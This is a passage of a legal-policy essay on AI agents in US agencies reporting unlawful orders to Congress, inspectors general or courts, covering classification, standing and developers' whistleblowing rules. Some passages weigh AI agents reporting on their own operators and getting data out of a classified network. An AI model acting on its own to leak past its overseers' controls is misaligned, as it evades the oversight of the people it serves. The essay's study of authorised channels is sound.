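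On August 12, 2019, an intelligence officer submitted a complaint that President Trump had pressed Ukraine's president to investigate Joe Biden, a likely election opponent. The inspector general, Michael Atkinson, found it credible and sent it to the acting director, Joseph Maguire, on August 26, the last day allowed. Maguire had until September 2 to forward it to Congress, but he kept it after consulting White House lawyers and the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel. The office concluded that the complaint was not an urgent concern because it was about the president's diplomacy and not about an intelligence activity under the director's authority.

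Atkinson disagreed, and on September 9 he told the committees that the complaint existed, without revealing its contents. That led Adam Schiff, the House committee's chairman, to issue a subpoena. Maguire handed over the complaint on September 25, 44 days after the officer had filed it. The House impeached Trump in December, and the Senate acquitted him the following February. The officer had no clear right to take the complaint directly to the committees, because the law allows this when an inspector general finds a complaint not credible or passes it on inaccurately, and Atkinson had done neither.

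The White House had also withheld military aid for Ukraine. The Comptroller General's office, GAO, found that this violated the Impoundment Control Act, but it issued its decision in January 2020, four months after the White House had released the aid. Atkinson's short letter had much more influence because it arrived while the executive branch was still withholding the complaint.

The second complaint was about the director herself. In May 2025 an intelligence employee alleged that Tulsi Gabbard, then Director of National Intelligence, had restricted access to a classified intelligence report for political reasons. Her office denied this. In June the acting inspector general concluded that the allegation against her did not appear credible. Gabbard therefore had no duty to forward the complaint, but the employee could still go to the committees after getting security instructions from her.

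In November the employee's lawyer, Andrew Bakaj of Whistleblower Aid, accused Gabbard's office of stalling. Gabbard said nobody had told her until December that she needed to give instructions. The complaint reached the Gang of Eight in early February 2026, more than eight months after the employee had filed it and as the dispute became public. Democrats said she had ignored the 21-day limit. Gabbard answered that the limit applied only to complaints an inspector general had found credible, and the wording of the law seems to support her. But this means the subject of a complaint can control when Congress hears about it, with no deadline.

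The Senate Intelligence Committee proposed a remedy in May 2026. Section 306 of the U.S. Senate's *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), S. 4615, would let the employee go to the committees if the director has not provided instructions within seven days. It would make the same change for CIA employees. Under this rule, the Gabbard complaint could have reached the committees in the summer of 2025. The rule would have made no difference in 2019, when the director was blocking a complaint that the inspector general had found credible. The employee would also still have to obey any instructions given within the seven days, so a director could give ones that are very hard to follow.

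### An AI agent as a backup reporter

A backup report is the existing kind of notice closest to an AI report. The Comptroller General and the intelligence employee each report on somebody else, who may not want Congress to know. An AI agent that reported an unlawful instruction would do the same.

The backup laws also show that Congress can write a trigger narrower than "something unlawful happened". One of the Comptroller General's triggers is that an agency is withholding money and the president has sent no message about it. An AI agent that processes an agency's payments could observe both facts if it could see the payment records and a list of the messages sent to Congress. It could also compare signed agreements with the State Department's monthly reports. In both cases, the agent would report a missing notice without having to decide whether the underlying policy was legal.

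An AI agent would still need some legal judgment. The Impoundment Control Act lets an agency delay spending while it reviews a contract, but not because it dislikes the programme. GAO has found some delays legal, including a 2021 pause in building the border wall, and others illegal. An AI agent that reported every slow payment would send Congress many false alarms.

The comparison is much weaker for the reporter's position. The Comptroller General has lawyers, investigators and a legal right to see agencies' records. Before ruling on the Bergdahl exchange, GAO asked the Defense Department for the facts and its legal arguments, and waited more than five weeks for the full answers. An AI agent inside the department might have known the dates of the transfer and the letters, but it would have had no established way to ask the department's lawyers for their defence, so its report would have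 been closer to a tip than to a GAO decision.

The Comptroller General also has a legal duty to report, which an AI agent cannot have under current law. The intelligence whistleblower law doesn't cover AI agents either, since it applies to employees and people who work for contractors. Even when those people report, the executive branch maintains that the Constitution lets the president decide whether classified information goes to Congress.

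Independence is the most serious difference. The president cannot dismiss the Comptroller General, who works for Congress. Inspectors general have less protection. Trump removed Atkinson in April 2020, saying he had lost confidence in him. In January 2025 he dismissed about 17 other inspectors general without giving Congress the 30 days' notice the law requires. A federal judge ruled the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate the eight who sued.

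An agency that owns an AI agent would have much more control over it than a president has over an inspector general. The agency could rewrite the agent's instructions, cut off its access to the payment records or switch it off, presumably without having to notify Congress. Officials planning to withhold money illegally could take one of these steps first, so that the agent never produced a report for them to stall.

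The Ukraine and Gabbard complaints also depended on people who kept pressing after the director's office failed to pass them on. Atkinson wrote to the committees in 2019, and Bakaj complained about the delay in 2025. An AI agent could not hire a lawyer if the director's office failed to act on its report. It would do better to send its evidence to an inspector general or to GAO, either of which could check the evidence, ask the agency for an explanation and report to Congress in its own name.

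## Secrecy: who may send a report and who may receive it

An inspector general or a committee can check an AI agent's evidence only if the law allows them to see it. Much of the evidence about covert action, military operations or surveillance would be classified, and a person who gives classified information to someone not entitled to receive it can go to prison. The president and senior officials rarely face this problem when they send a notice, because they have authority over the secrets in it. An AI agent reporting its own agency would not have that authority.

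### Who may see classified information

Executive Order 13526, which President Obama signed in 2009, sets three conditions for access to classified information. A person needs a clearance, which means an agency has found them eligible, usually after a background investigation. They must sign a nondisclosure agreement. They must also have a need to know the particular item, so an analyst with a top secret clearance who works on Russia can't read top secret files about Iran out of curiosity. The order defines need to know as a determination made "within the executive branch".

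Members of Congress can see classified material by virtue of their office and don't need a clearance. If they needed one, the agencies they oversee could reject them. House members swear an oath not to disclose classified information without authorisation. Federal judges don't need a clearance either, under security procedures that the chief justice issued for criminal trials involving secret evidence. The people who work for members and judges do need clearance.

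| Recipient | Clearance needed? | What else limits access |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Member of Congress | No | Committee membership, limited notices such as those to the Gang of Eight, and the executive's view of need to know |
| Congressional staff | Yes | Need to know, and any limit on the member they work for |
| Federal judge | No | The judge needs a case or application that involves the material |
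| Law clerk or other court staff | Yes | Need to know, which normally depends on the judge's cases |
| FISC amicus | Yes | The court's view of what is relevant, and national security |
| GAO auditor | Yes | GAO cannot sue for records of activities that the president designates as foreign intelligence |

The executive branch usually investigates congressional staff and decides whether to grant them security clearances, so it has some influence over who can help a committee understand a secret report. An AI expert who joined a committee's staff could wait months for a clearance.

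The executive can also use the need-to-know requirement to exclude people who have already passed the security check. Al-Haramain, an Islamic charity in Oregon, sued over warrantless surveillance after the government accidentally gave the charity's lawyers a classified document. The government later found two of them suitable for top secret access. But the director of the National Security Agency decided that they had no need to know, and the government argued that the judge could not overrule him. The judge decided the case on public evidence, and an appeals court overturned the ruling in 2012 for an unrelated reason.

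Members of Congress can face the same obstacle. The Secretary of Defense must normally send the defence committees reports on "special access programs", which have tighter security than ordinary secrets. For the most sensitive programmes, the secretary can withhold information from the reports and give it only to each committee's chair and senior minority member. If an AI agent working in such a programme wrote to a whole committee, most of the recipients would be people the Pentagon had deliberately not told.

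Congress also restricts access. In 2013 the House Intelligence Committee refused to give Representative Alan Grayson, who was not on the committee, documents he had requested about the National Security Agency's surveillance. The committees could use this power to prepare for AI reports by choosing which members would receive the most sensitive ones. According to the Congressional Research Service, a 1980 Senate report suggested that a committee could designate certain members to receive highly sensitive information on its behalf. If the committees chose those members themselves, a president would find it harder to argue that a report had gone to too many people.

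### The president's claim to control the sender

An official may lack the right to send a committee a secret that the committee has a right to see. The executive branch argues that the president controls what subordinates disclose, relying heavily on *Department of the Navy v. Egan*, a 1988 Supreme Court case. Thomas Egan lost his job as a labourer at a submarine base because the Navy denied him a clearance. He had convictions for assault and for possessing a gun as a felon, and had failed to disclose two earlier convictions. Egan appealed to the Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears civil servants' complaints about dismissals. The Court held, by five votes to three, that the board could not review the Navy's reasons for denying the clearance.

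The Court wrote that the president's authority to control access to national security information comes mainly from the Constitution and "exists quite apart from any explicit congressional grant". Government lawyers have often quoted this passage, but the Court called the question before it a narrow one about the board's powers under a statute. It also said that courts hesitate to intrude on the executive in these matters "unless Congress specifically has provided otherwise". The case did not involve anyone trying to inform Congress, so *Egan* is weak authority for stopping an official who already has lawful access from reporting a crime to a committee.

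In 1998 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel argued that a bill the Senate had passed by 93 votes to 1 was unconstitutional. The bill would have let intelligence employees take classified evidence of serious wrongdoing directly to Congress. Randolph Moss, a deputy head of the office, told the House Intelligence Committee that the president, as commander in chief and head of the executive branch, must be able to decide whether and how a subordinate gives secrets to Congress. The two branches normally negotiate over sensitive information. Congress may, for example, ask for a document and accept a briefing or an edited copy instead. An employee who sends the document without permission removes any chance to negotiate.

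This is a reasonable concern, especially if an employee misunderstands the programme or sends far more than the committee needs. The Constitution also protects members from prosecution for what they say in Congress. Senator Mike Gravel used that protection in 1971 to read from the Pentagon Papers at a subcommittee hearing. But the argument is much less convincing when the president gave the order in question, because the person the evidence incriminates then decides whether Congress should see it.

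### Congress's answer

Congress first dealt with a version of this problem in 1912, long before the modern classification system existed. Presidents Theodore Roosevelt and William Howard Taft had ordered federal employees not to approach Congress except through the heads of their departments, and Congress responded with the Lloyd-La Follette Act. Section 7211 of Title 5 of the U.S. Code still protects employees' right "to furnish information to either House of Congress", or to a committee or member, and provides that this right "may not be interfered with or denied". The section has no exception for secrets. It also has no penalty for officials who violate it and no procedure for employees to enforce it.

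Congress bases its wider claim on its constitutional powers. It raises and funds the armed forces, makes rules for them, investigates the executive and can impeach the president, and it needs information to do any of this well. It has also long regulated secrets, for example through the Atomic Energy Act, which sets separate rules for information about nuclear weapons. When Congress created the urgent-concern procedure in 1998, it found that it has a "need to know" about allegations of wrongdoing in the executive branch, and that there was no basis in law for requiring employees to get permission before taking classified evidence of wrongdoing to the intelligence committees.

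The procedure was a compromise, since complaints to Congress go through an inspector general and the head of an agency. Neither side gave up its legal position, and President Clinton stated when he signed the bill that it did not limit his constitutional authority to control disclosures to Congress.

Courts have avoided deciding whether Congress or the executive branch is right. In 1987 Congress barred agencies from spending money to enforce nondisclosure agreements that obstructed employees' communications with Congress. A federal district judge struck down the restriction the following year, citing *Egan*. In *American Foreign Service Association v. Garfinkel* (1989), the Supreme Court set that ruling aside and told the judge not to decide the constitutional question unless it was unavoidable, and the case ended without a decision on it.

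An older dispute more closely resembles the situation of a company that supplies AI to the government. In the 1970s a House subcommittee subpoenaed AT&T for letters in which the FBI had asked it to help with wiretaps. AT&T was ready to comply, so the Justice Department sued to stop it. The federal appeals court in Washington rejected the claim that the president alone could decide what national security information Congress might see. It also rejected the House's argument that courts had no power to block the subpoena. The court proposed a procedure for committee staff to inspect a sample of the documents, and the two sides later settled.

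The courts have therefore settled that the board in *Egan* cannot second-guess a clearance decision, but not whether Congress may give an executive employee a right to send it classified evidence against the president's wishes. Congress seems to have the better argument when the evidence concerns a crime and goes to a committee with secure rooms and cleared staff, because the information stays hidden from foreign governments and the president loses mainly the ability to hide it from Congress. Congress's argument is weaker if the employee can send the evidence to any one of its 535 members.

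### An AI agent on a classified network

Agencies authorise software to run on a classified network rather than giving it a clearance. An official first reviews the system's security, decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable and signs an authorisation to operate. The Pentagon calls a program or device with its own digital identity a "non-person entity". The agency decides which files the program can open, and an AI agent that works with a particular official's permissions may access only what that official can access. An agency can withdraw a program's authorisation without giving it the reasons and chance to appeal that an employee who loses a clearance normally gets.

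An AI agent is not an "employee" under the Lloyd-La Follette Act either. For most civil service law, Title 5 defines an employee as an officer or an "individual" whom an official has appointed to the civil service. In 2022 a federal appeals court held that an AI system could not be an inventor because "individual" in patent law means a human being. A court would very probably read Title 5 the same way.

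A law also protects human officials who refuse illegal orders. *When told to break the law, must feds just follow orders?* (Gotbaum and O'Keefe, 2026) describes the Follow the Rules Act of 2017, which bars agencies from firing, demoting or otherwise punishing federal employees for refusing an order that would break a law, rule or regulation. A body such as the Merit Systems Protection Board, not the employee, makes the final decision on whether the order is illegal. (This is Sean O'Keefe, a professor emeritus at Syracuse University, not the Cullen O'Keefe who works on law-following AI.)

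Congress passed the act unanimously, but Gotbaum and O'Keefe write that most federal employees have never heard of it. They say many Social Security Administration employees feared for their jobs and so kept giving a White House cost-cutting team access to records after a court had prohibited it. The act also leaves out the main intelligence agencies, where many of the most secret orders would arise. Extending it to AI agents would achieve little, since an AI agent has no salary or career to protect. An agency that dislikes a model's refusals can replace the model, and a law to prevent that would have to regulate the agency's choice of software.

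If an AI agent sent a secret to a committee, prosecutors could not charge the software, but they might investigate the official who approved the connection or the engineer who configured it. An engineer could reduce that risk by reading the agent's log and personally submitting the evidence through the urgent-concern procedure. O'Keefe and colleagues ask whether AI tools could give whistleblowers an anonymous, untraceable way to reach inspectors general and Congress. This would be difficult on a classified network, because agencies record what users do there to catch spies and leakers.

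The agent also needs a way to send the message. Classified networks have no ordinary connection to the public internet, and an agency must approve any link that carries data out of them, so an agent inside one could not email a senator's public address. It could write a warning in its own log, but its operator might be the only person who reads the log. An operator could also prevent reports without forbidding them, by not giving the agent an email tool. An agent that found another way out would be doing what a hostile intruder does, and the network's defenders would have good reason to stop it whatever the message said.

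### Naming a committee in advance

Congress could deal with part of the problem by naming a committee as an authorised recipient before any report exists. It has already written several narrower rules of this kind.

A 1951 law makes it a crime to disclose secrets about codes and intercepted communications, but exempts information given to a congressional committee "upon lawful demand". The Intelligence Identities Protection Act of 1982, which punishes people who expose undercover agents, allows anyone to send an agent's identity directly to either intelligence committee, even if the committee has not asked for it. Whistleblower law also protects some civil servants who give Congress classified evidence of wrongdoing. The evidence must come from an agency outside the intelligence community and must not reveal intelligence sources or methods.

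A statute for AI agents could treat a report sent to an intelligence committee's secure system as an authorised disclosure. Because an exemption from prosecution doesn't help software that cannot reach the committee, the statute would also have to require agencies to build and maintain a connection to that system, which none of the older laws does. Congress could refuse to fund AI agents on classified networks until the connection worked.

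The constitutional objection from 1998 would remain, but it would be weaker in one respect. Moss objected to letting individual employees decide what to disclose, whereas under the new statute Congress would decide in advance which events to report and where the reports should go. The AI agent would have very little discretion if the trigger were a missing approval or a missing finding. But if it were any order that the agent considered unlawful, the president's lawyers could reasonably argue that Congress had given a machine the power it could not give an employee.

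The objection would be stronger in another respect, because an automatic report would skip the executive branch's usual review. The president would have no chance to protect an informant's name or offer a briefing instead. A single channel for reports on the government's most questionable secret operations would also be an obvious target for foreign spies.

Congress could address some of this with a short delay. The system could immediately tell the committee that a report exists, as the inspector general did with the Ukraine complaint, and the president could have a few days to object to particular details before the contents are sent. A president could still object to everything, but the committee would know to ask for the report, and the president would have to defend the refusal.

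### What AI developers allow

Even with a lawful recipient and a working connection, a model might not send a report, because its developer may have trained it not to. Models do not always follow their developers' rules, and *Why Do Language Model Agents Whistleblow?* found that how often models blew the whistle in staged tests varied widely between model families. The rules still show how developers want their models to behave.

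OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, barred them from "acting as an enforcer of laws or morality" and gave whistleblowing as an example. Neither the businesses that build on OpenAI's models nor their users could override this root-level rule. A note added that "our models should not autonomously whistleblow", but that OpenAI monitors use automatically. After human review, the company may refer cases to the police if they involve an imminent threat of serious physical harm or another severe risk to public safety. That arrangement would probably not help on a classified network, where OpenAI's reviewers may be unable to see what an agency is doing.

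OpenAI later explained this approach. The company aims to benefit humanity, but this is "not a goal we want our models to pursue autonomously". If models chose which instructions to obey according to OpenAI's view of what is good for society, the company would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". It prefers models to follow a chain of command, which runs from the Model Spec and OpenAI's instructions down to those of developers and users.

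OpenAI published a new edition of its Model Spec on October 29, 2026. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* describes the aim as good judgment in situations that instructions do not cover, while "remaining faithful to human intent and oversight". Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found the new edition "philosophically and practically similar" to the old one, with the chain of command fundamentally unchanged. Under a new section, models should support human oversight and flag evidence that someone has compromised it. Under another addition, they should not get around restrictions by delegating a task or acting indirectly. An agent that followed these rules could tell its overseers that an order looked illegal, but it could not evade a ban on outside messages by asking another program to send one.

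Anthropic also rules out most outside reporting, but for different reasons. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) accept that an AI could in principle be justified in reporting severe misconduct to an outside body after exhausting its other options. For now, they want Claude to essentially rule out unauthorised reporting, because they do not think its judgment is good enough yet, they think mistakes could do serious harm, and society has not prepared for such reports. Claude may object to an instruction, decline to take part, or use a reporting channel that someone with the proper authority has given it.

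Government users may not get a model that follows these rules exactly. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* covers "mainline, general-access Claude models", and the company acknowledges that some models for specialised uses "don’t fully fit this constitution". It does not name them, but the versions of Claude it announced for national security agencies in 2025 are obvious candidates. Congress would therefore need to know which rules the model on a particular network follows, and it may not be able to learn this from the public document.

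Anthropic's objections could weaken with time, if models' judgment improves and governments create channels for receiving reports. OpenAI's objection would apply even to a model that was always right, because it concerns who gives the model its goals. A reporting statute could still fit both companies' rules if it required the agency to instruct its AI agents to send certain reports to a named committee. An agent that sent one would then be following its chain of command through an authorised channel. But if the agency broke the law by not giving that instruction, the model would have no permission to report on its own.

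## Standing: when a court can act on a report

A federal court, unlike a committee, can order an agency to stop breaking the law, but the Constitution limits the court's power to "cases" and "controversies".

The Supreme Court applied this limit as early as 1793, when the justices declined to answer 29 questions about American neutrality in the war between Britain and France. Thomas Jefferson, then secretary of state, had sent the questions for President Washington. Federal courts still refuse to give advisory opinions, meaning legal advice that settles no dispute between parties. An AI agent that wrote to a federal judge to ask whether an order was lawful would be asking for an advisory opinion. Massachusetts and a few other states let the governor or legislature put legal questions to the state's highest court, so a legislature in one of those states that received an AI report might get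 an answer that Congress could not.

### What a plaintiff must show

To have standing, a plaintiff must have a concrete and personal injury that has happened or is about to happen. The defendant's conduct must be the cause of the injury, and a court ruling must be likely to remedy it.

*Little v. Barreme*, a shipping case from 1804, easily meets all three requirements. *Reasserting Congressional War Powers* (Ruhl, 2026) places it among the early cases in which judges enforced Congress's limits on military force. Congress had authorised the navy to seize certain ships sailing to French ports. The president's orders also covered ships sailing from them, and a navy captain captured one on its way to a Danish port. The owners had lost the use of their ship, the captain had caused the loss, and money could make up for it. The Supreme Court held the captain liable even though he had followed orders.

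The shipowners wanted compensation. Somebody with a report about an unlawful order may want less than that, or more, and the requirements differ.

| What the reporter wants | What it takes |
| --- | --- |
| To be heard | A case that somebody else has brought, and a judge or party willing to use the information |
| To start a case | Standing, a law that lets this plaintiff sue, and a court with power over this kind of claim |
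| To obtain an order | A case that meets those conditions, a win on the law, and a remedy that the court has power to impose |

### Why members of Congress usually cannot sue

A member of Congress who receives a notice and thinks the president is breaking the law usually lacks standing to sue under the Supreme Court's decision in *Raines v. Byrd* (1997). In that case, six members who had voted against the Line Item Veto Act, which let the president cancel individual spending items after signing them into law, sued to have it struck down. The act allowed any member to sue, but the Court held, by seven votes to two, that the six lacked standing because the act reduced the power of Congress as a whole and did not injure them personally. The next year New York City and others who had lost money through cancellations sued, and the Court struck the act down.

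The Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Standing to Sue* explains that Congress can waive some judge-made limits on lawsuits, but not constitutional limits. A law requiring AI reports therefore could not solve the standing problem simply by allowing any member of Congress to sue to enforce it.

Lower courts have applied *Raines* to suits over war powers. In *Campbell v. Clinton* (2000), 31 members of Congress argued that President Clinton had broken the War Powers Resolution by bombing Yugoslavia for more than 60 days. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, held that they lacked standing, partly because Congress could have stopped the campaign by passing a law or cutting off money. In *Kucinich v. Obama* (2011), a district judge dismissed a suit by ten members over Libya for similar reasons. Tom Campbell, who led the Yugoslavia suit, warned this year that future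 presidents "will be emboldened" if Congress does nothing about Iran, according to the Washington Examiner's *The long unanswered question of the War Powers Act’s constitutionality*.

The reasoning in *Campbell* has a weakness, since a president can veto a law that would stop a war. But judges have good reason to be cautious. If any member of Congress could sue, those who lost a vote could continue the argument in court, and judges would spend much of their time settling political disputes.

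The main exception comes from *Coleman v. Miller* (1939). The Kansas senate split 20–20 on ratifying a constitutional amendment, which would normally have defeated it, but the lieutenant governor broke the tie in favour. The Supreme Court let the losing senators sue because officials had given their votes no effect. The Court has since said that this exception covers at most legislators whose votes were enough to pass or defeat a specific measure.

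Members who voted in June for the concurrent resolution on Iran have a better claim to this exception than Campbell had. Their side won in both chambers, and the president ignored the result. The government would answer that under *Chadha* the resolution never had legal force, so the votes achieved everything they legally could. Scott Anderson, who led the expert session that Brookings summarised, thought that individual members almost certainly lack standing to sue over Iran.

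### Rights that belong to individual members

A dispute about immigration detention may show whether Congress can get around *Raines* by giving each member a personal right to information. Since 2020, Congress has barred the Department of Homeland Security from using its annual funding to keep members out of detention facilities they want to inspect. The provision adds that nothing in it requires members to give notice. In June 2025, ICE began demanding seven days' notice, and twelve House Democrats sued after it turned them away.

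In *Neguse v. U.S. Immigration and Customs Enforcement* (2025), Judge Jia Cobb of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia sided with the members of Congress who sued. She found that ICE had likely injured them in two ways, by keeping them out of buildings they had a right to enter and by denying them information about conditions inside. She compared the members to people who request documents under the Freedom of Information Act. Anyone may request a document, but only someone who has been refused can sue. Similarly, a member who never tried to visit a facility would have no case.

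The government appealed after Cobb blocked a second version of the rule. In May the appeals court refused to suspend her ruling during the appeal. Judge Neomi Rao agreed with that result but argued in the D.C. Circuit's *Neguse v. U.S. Immigration and Customs Enforcement* (2026) that the members very probably lack standing. She wrote that members inspect these buildings to oversee the executive, and that oversight is a power of Congress that no statute can turn into a personal right. The court scheduled oral argument for November 3, according to The Dispute Index's *Neguse v. ICE* (2026).

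In 2020 the same appeals court had accepted an argument like Cobb's. Members of the House oversight committee had sued for records about Trump's Washington hotel under a 1928 law that lets any seven of them request information from the executive. After the Supreme Court agreed to review the decision, the members dropped their suit, and the Court vacated the ruling without deciding who was right.

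Congress could write an AI reporting law on the ICE model that entitles each named committee member to a copy of every report. If Cobb is right, a member who did not get one could sue for it. That lawsuit would be useful, but it would not give the member standing to challenge the order described in the report.

Cobb's comparison with document requests seems sound on the question of injury, since each of the twelve members tried and failed to enter a particular building. But *Raines* also involved a statute that authorized members to sue, and the Supreme Court has been reluctant since then to find that legislators have standing, so Congress would be unwise to make a notice law depend on her view.

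### When a whole chamber sues

Courts have been more willing to hear a committee or chamber that sues over its own loss. In 2008 the House Judiciary Committee, acting on a resolution of the full House, sued the White House to enforce subpoenas. A district judge held that the committee had standing, distinguishing it from individual members with diffuse complaints, as the Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Participation in Article III Courts* notes. In 2020 the full D.C. Circuit reached the same conclusion about a subpoena to Don McGahn, a former White House counsel. McGahn testified under a settlement in June 2021, more than two years after the committee issued the subpoena, so a chamber with standing may still get an urgent answer too late.

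A chamber with standing to demand information may not have standing to challenge what it learns. The Congressional Research Service's *House of Representatives v. Burwell* identifies that case as the first to consider whether the House could sue over an institutional injury unrelated to information. In 2015 a district judge let the House sue the Obama administration for paying insurers under its health care law with money Congress had allegedly not provided, because Congress controls spending. She did not let it sue over a delay in the law's requirement that employers offer insurance, which she saw as a disagreement about how to carry out a statute.

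According to the Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Participation in Litigation*, a congressional plaintiff usually cannot sue solely because the executive is misapplying a statute. An AI agent's report that an agency was spending money Congress had never approved might still help the House sue. A report that the same agency was searching homes without warrants probably would not, although the residents could sue.

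The Iran war could test how far an authorised suit can go. In July, Representatives John Larson and Gregory Meeks introduced a resolution to make the House sue the president, according to the Office of Rep. John Larson's *Larson, Meeks File Resolution to Enforce War Powers Resolution in Court* (2026). Larson had announced earlier that week that he was preparing his own legal action. The resolution's text (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) covers claims about the 60-day limit and the concurrent resolution. The House Foreign Affairs Committee Democrats' *Meeks Drops Resolution Compelling Speaker Johnson to File Iran WPR Lawsuit* says that making the Speaker the lead plaintiff would help with concerns about standing. The Democratic majority that takes over in January could authorise a suit without compelling a Republican Speaker.

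The House may lack standing to sue on its own. In *Virginia House of Delegates v. Bethune-Hill* (2019), the Supreme Court held that one chamber of a state legislature could not sue to defend a power that belonged to both. The power to declare war also belongs to both chambers of Congress. Anderson suggested that Congress could authorise a suit on behalf of the whole body by concurrent resolution, which would avoid this problem if the Senate agreed.

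People outside Congress may have a simpler claim to standing. The experts at the Brookings session thought that members of the armed forces had the strongest case and employers of deployed troops the weakest. The owner of a seized ship could also contest the blockade's legality if the government asked an American court for title to the ship. As of late May, the government had avoided doing so. *Congress Failed Again to Stop Trump’s Iran War* (Hurowitz, 2026) reported that in September NIAC Action, an Iranian American advocacy group, asked a federal court in Washington to declare the war unconstitutional. The group sued on behalf of Iranian Americans and will probably need to identify at least one whom the war has personally injured.

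### Standing without a court that can help

Outside groups spent eight years trying to obtain the FISC's secret opinions. They won on standing and still got no order.

In 2013, after Edward Snowden's leaks, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and a Yale Law School clinic asked the court to release its opinions on bulk data collection. They argued that the First Amendment gives the public a right to read important judicial rulings. The government released some opinions with passages blacked out, and the groups asked the court to review the deletions. In January 2017, Judge Rosemary Collyer dismissed the request because the groups lacked standing.

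The full court reversed her that November by six votes to five. The majority reasoned that the withheld text was a concrete loss and that the groups had a serious argument that the Constitution entitled them to it. They did not have to prove they would win in order to be heard. The dissenters thought the groups could not be injured by losing something no court had ever recognised as their right. The Court of Review agreed with the majority in March 2018.

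In 2020 the FISC rejected the First Amendment claim. It also dismissed a broader ACLU request for other significant opinions issued since the attacks of September 11, 2001, because Congress had given it power over surveillance matters and not over claims by the public. The Court of Review said it could not hear an appeal. The groups asked the Supreme Court to step in, but it declined in November 2021, with Justices Neil Gorsuch and Sonia Sotomayor dissenting.

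This result matters for AI agents because the FISC is a natural place to report illegal surveillance. Even if an AI agent had standing, the court would need a statute giving it the power to hear the agent's complaint. Congress could write one, as it did for companies that challenge government directives.

### An AI agent as the plaintiff

*Law-Following AI* would make AI agents "legal actors", meaning that the law would treat their actions as their own and impose duties on them. This status would not necessarily let an agent go to court when somebody told it to violate those duties. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that a legal actor could have duties without rights, just as people in comas have rights without duties. To the objection that an AI agent is only a tool, they reply that if a knife could perceive an imminent murder and retract its blade, the law could reasonably require it to do so.

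The argument supports a duty to refuse, but it does not provide standing, because a duty usually protects someone other than the one who bears it. If the law forbids an FBI agent's AI system to search a senator's messages, and the FBI makes it do so, the senator suffers the injury.

Human officials can sometimes get standing when their orders conflict with their duty, but only because they have something to lose. In *Board of Education v. Allen* (1968), members of a New York school board objected to a law requiring them to lend textbooks to pupils at religious schools. The Supreme Court decided their case, noting that they had to choose between breaking their oath to the Constitution and probably losing their positions. Nathan Smith, an army captain, made a similar argument in 2016 about the war against Islamic State, which he considered unauthorised. A district judge held that he lacked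 standing, partly because following orders in a war of disputed legality would not violate his oath.

An AI agent has no such stake, because the agency can retrain it or switch it off without taking anything the law recognises as the agent's. A judge would also ask whether there was a real dispute, since an agency's own software suing the agency looks a lot like the government suing itself.

*Naruto v. Slater* (2018) shows why permission to sue is separate from constitutional standing. In 2011 a crested macaque named Naruto took pictures of himself in Indonesia with wildlife photographer David Slater's camera. People for the Ethical Treatment of Animals sued Slater for copyright infringement in Naruto's name. The federal appeals court in San Francisco held that Naruto had constitutional standing because the complaint alleged that he owned the photographs and had lost money from the infringement.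 The judges were following an earlier ruling, about whales and navy sonar, that animals could meet the constitutional test, though they plainly disliked it. Naruto still lost because the Copyright Act does not say that animals may sue.

Congress could give AI agents the statutory permission to sue that Naruto lacked. But an agent with duties and no rights owns nothing that an unlawful order could damage, so it would still lack the injury that the court found in Naruto's case. Congress could perhaps make such an injury possible by giving AI agents property or other protected interests, though that would be a strange reason to take such a large step.

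### Cases that other people bring

Congress can let someone sue over an injury to the government. The False Claims Act allows a private person to sue a company that has cheated the government and keep up to 30% of the money recovered. In *Vermont Agency of Natural Resources v. United States ex rel. Stevens* (2000), Jonathan Stevens, a former lawyer for a state agency, alleged that the agency had billed the federal government for hours its staff had not worked. The Supreme Court held that Stevens had standing because the act in effect assigned him part of the government's claim. His share of the money recovered would not have given him standing by itself, so Congress could not give an AI agent standing just by offering it a reward. Stevens still lost, because the act did not let private people sue a state.

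This route requires a human plaintiff, a financial claim that belongs to the United States, and a defendant other than the federal government. It could not be used against a president who ordered illegal surveillance, but it could be used against a contractor that certified that its AI agents would obey the law and then knowingly sold an agency agents that broke it. An engineer with the agents' logs could bring the case. But the Justice Department can take over such a suit and ask the judge to dismiss it, and courts usually grant the request. A federal judge in Florida also ruled in 2024 that these private suits are unconstitutional because they give executive power to people who have not been appointed to office.

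A judge who already has a case can appoint an expert to explain technical evidence, or a monitor to check that an agency is obeying an order. The judge usually needs a proven violation or a settlement before imposing a monitor. A monitor with access to an agency's systems could use AI to look for violations every day and report them to someone who can act on them. The appointee would probably have to be a person. The federal rules require a court-appointed master to swear to having no conflict of interest, and they let the parties question an expert under oath. The agency's own AI agent would also be a poor choice because the agency controls it.

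Government lawyers offer a quicker route when a case is already under way. Professional rules require a lawyer to correct a false statement of important fact before a court. If an agency's AI agent found that a sworn declaration was wrong, it could tell the lawyer handling the case, who would then have a personal duty to correct it. This works only if the agent can reach the lawyer and the lawyer is willing to take the risk. In April 2025 the Justice Department suspended and then fired Erez Reuveni after he acknowledged in court that the government had deported Kilmar Abrego Garcia to El Salvador by mistake.

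An AI agent could help most by supplying evidence to somebody who already has an injury, as the ICE whistleblowers did indirectly in *Gibson Brown v. Mullin*. In *Neguse*, both sides accepted that the department had used restricted money for its original notice rule. In January 2026 the department reissued the rule and said it would enforce it only with money from another law, which lacks the restriction. Records from an AI agent that processed the agency's payments would be valuable because they could show which account paid the staff who turned members away.

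The plaintiff would still have to obtain the records lawfully and show the court that they were genuine. The government could also invoke the state secrets privilege, which lets it keep some evidence out of a lawsuit entirely. The privilege would be a serious obstacle in a lawsuit over a secret surveillance programme, but only a minor one in a lawsuit over payroll at a detention centre.

Secret surveillance is also where people most need such evidence, since they often cannot prove that it has affected them. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), the Supreme Court voted 5–4 to dismiss a challenge to Section 702 because the lawyers, journalists and human rights groups suing could not show that the government was intercepting their messages. The Court added that criminal defendants could bring a challenge because prosecutors had to tell them when evidence came from this surveillance,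 as the government's lawyer had assured it. He later learned that prosecutors had not been telling defendants, and the Justice Department began sending the missing notices that October. An AI agent with access to both the surveillance records and the prosecution files could have found those defendants much earlier, and each of them would have had standing.

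## Capacity: how many reports would arrive and who would read them

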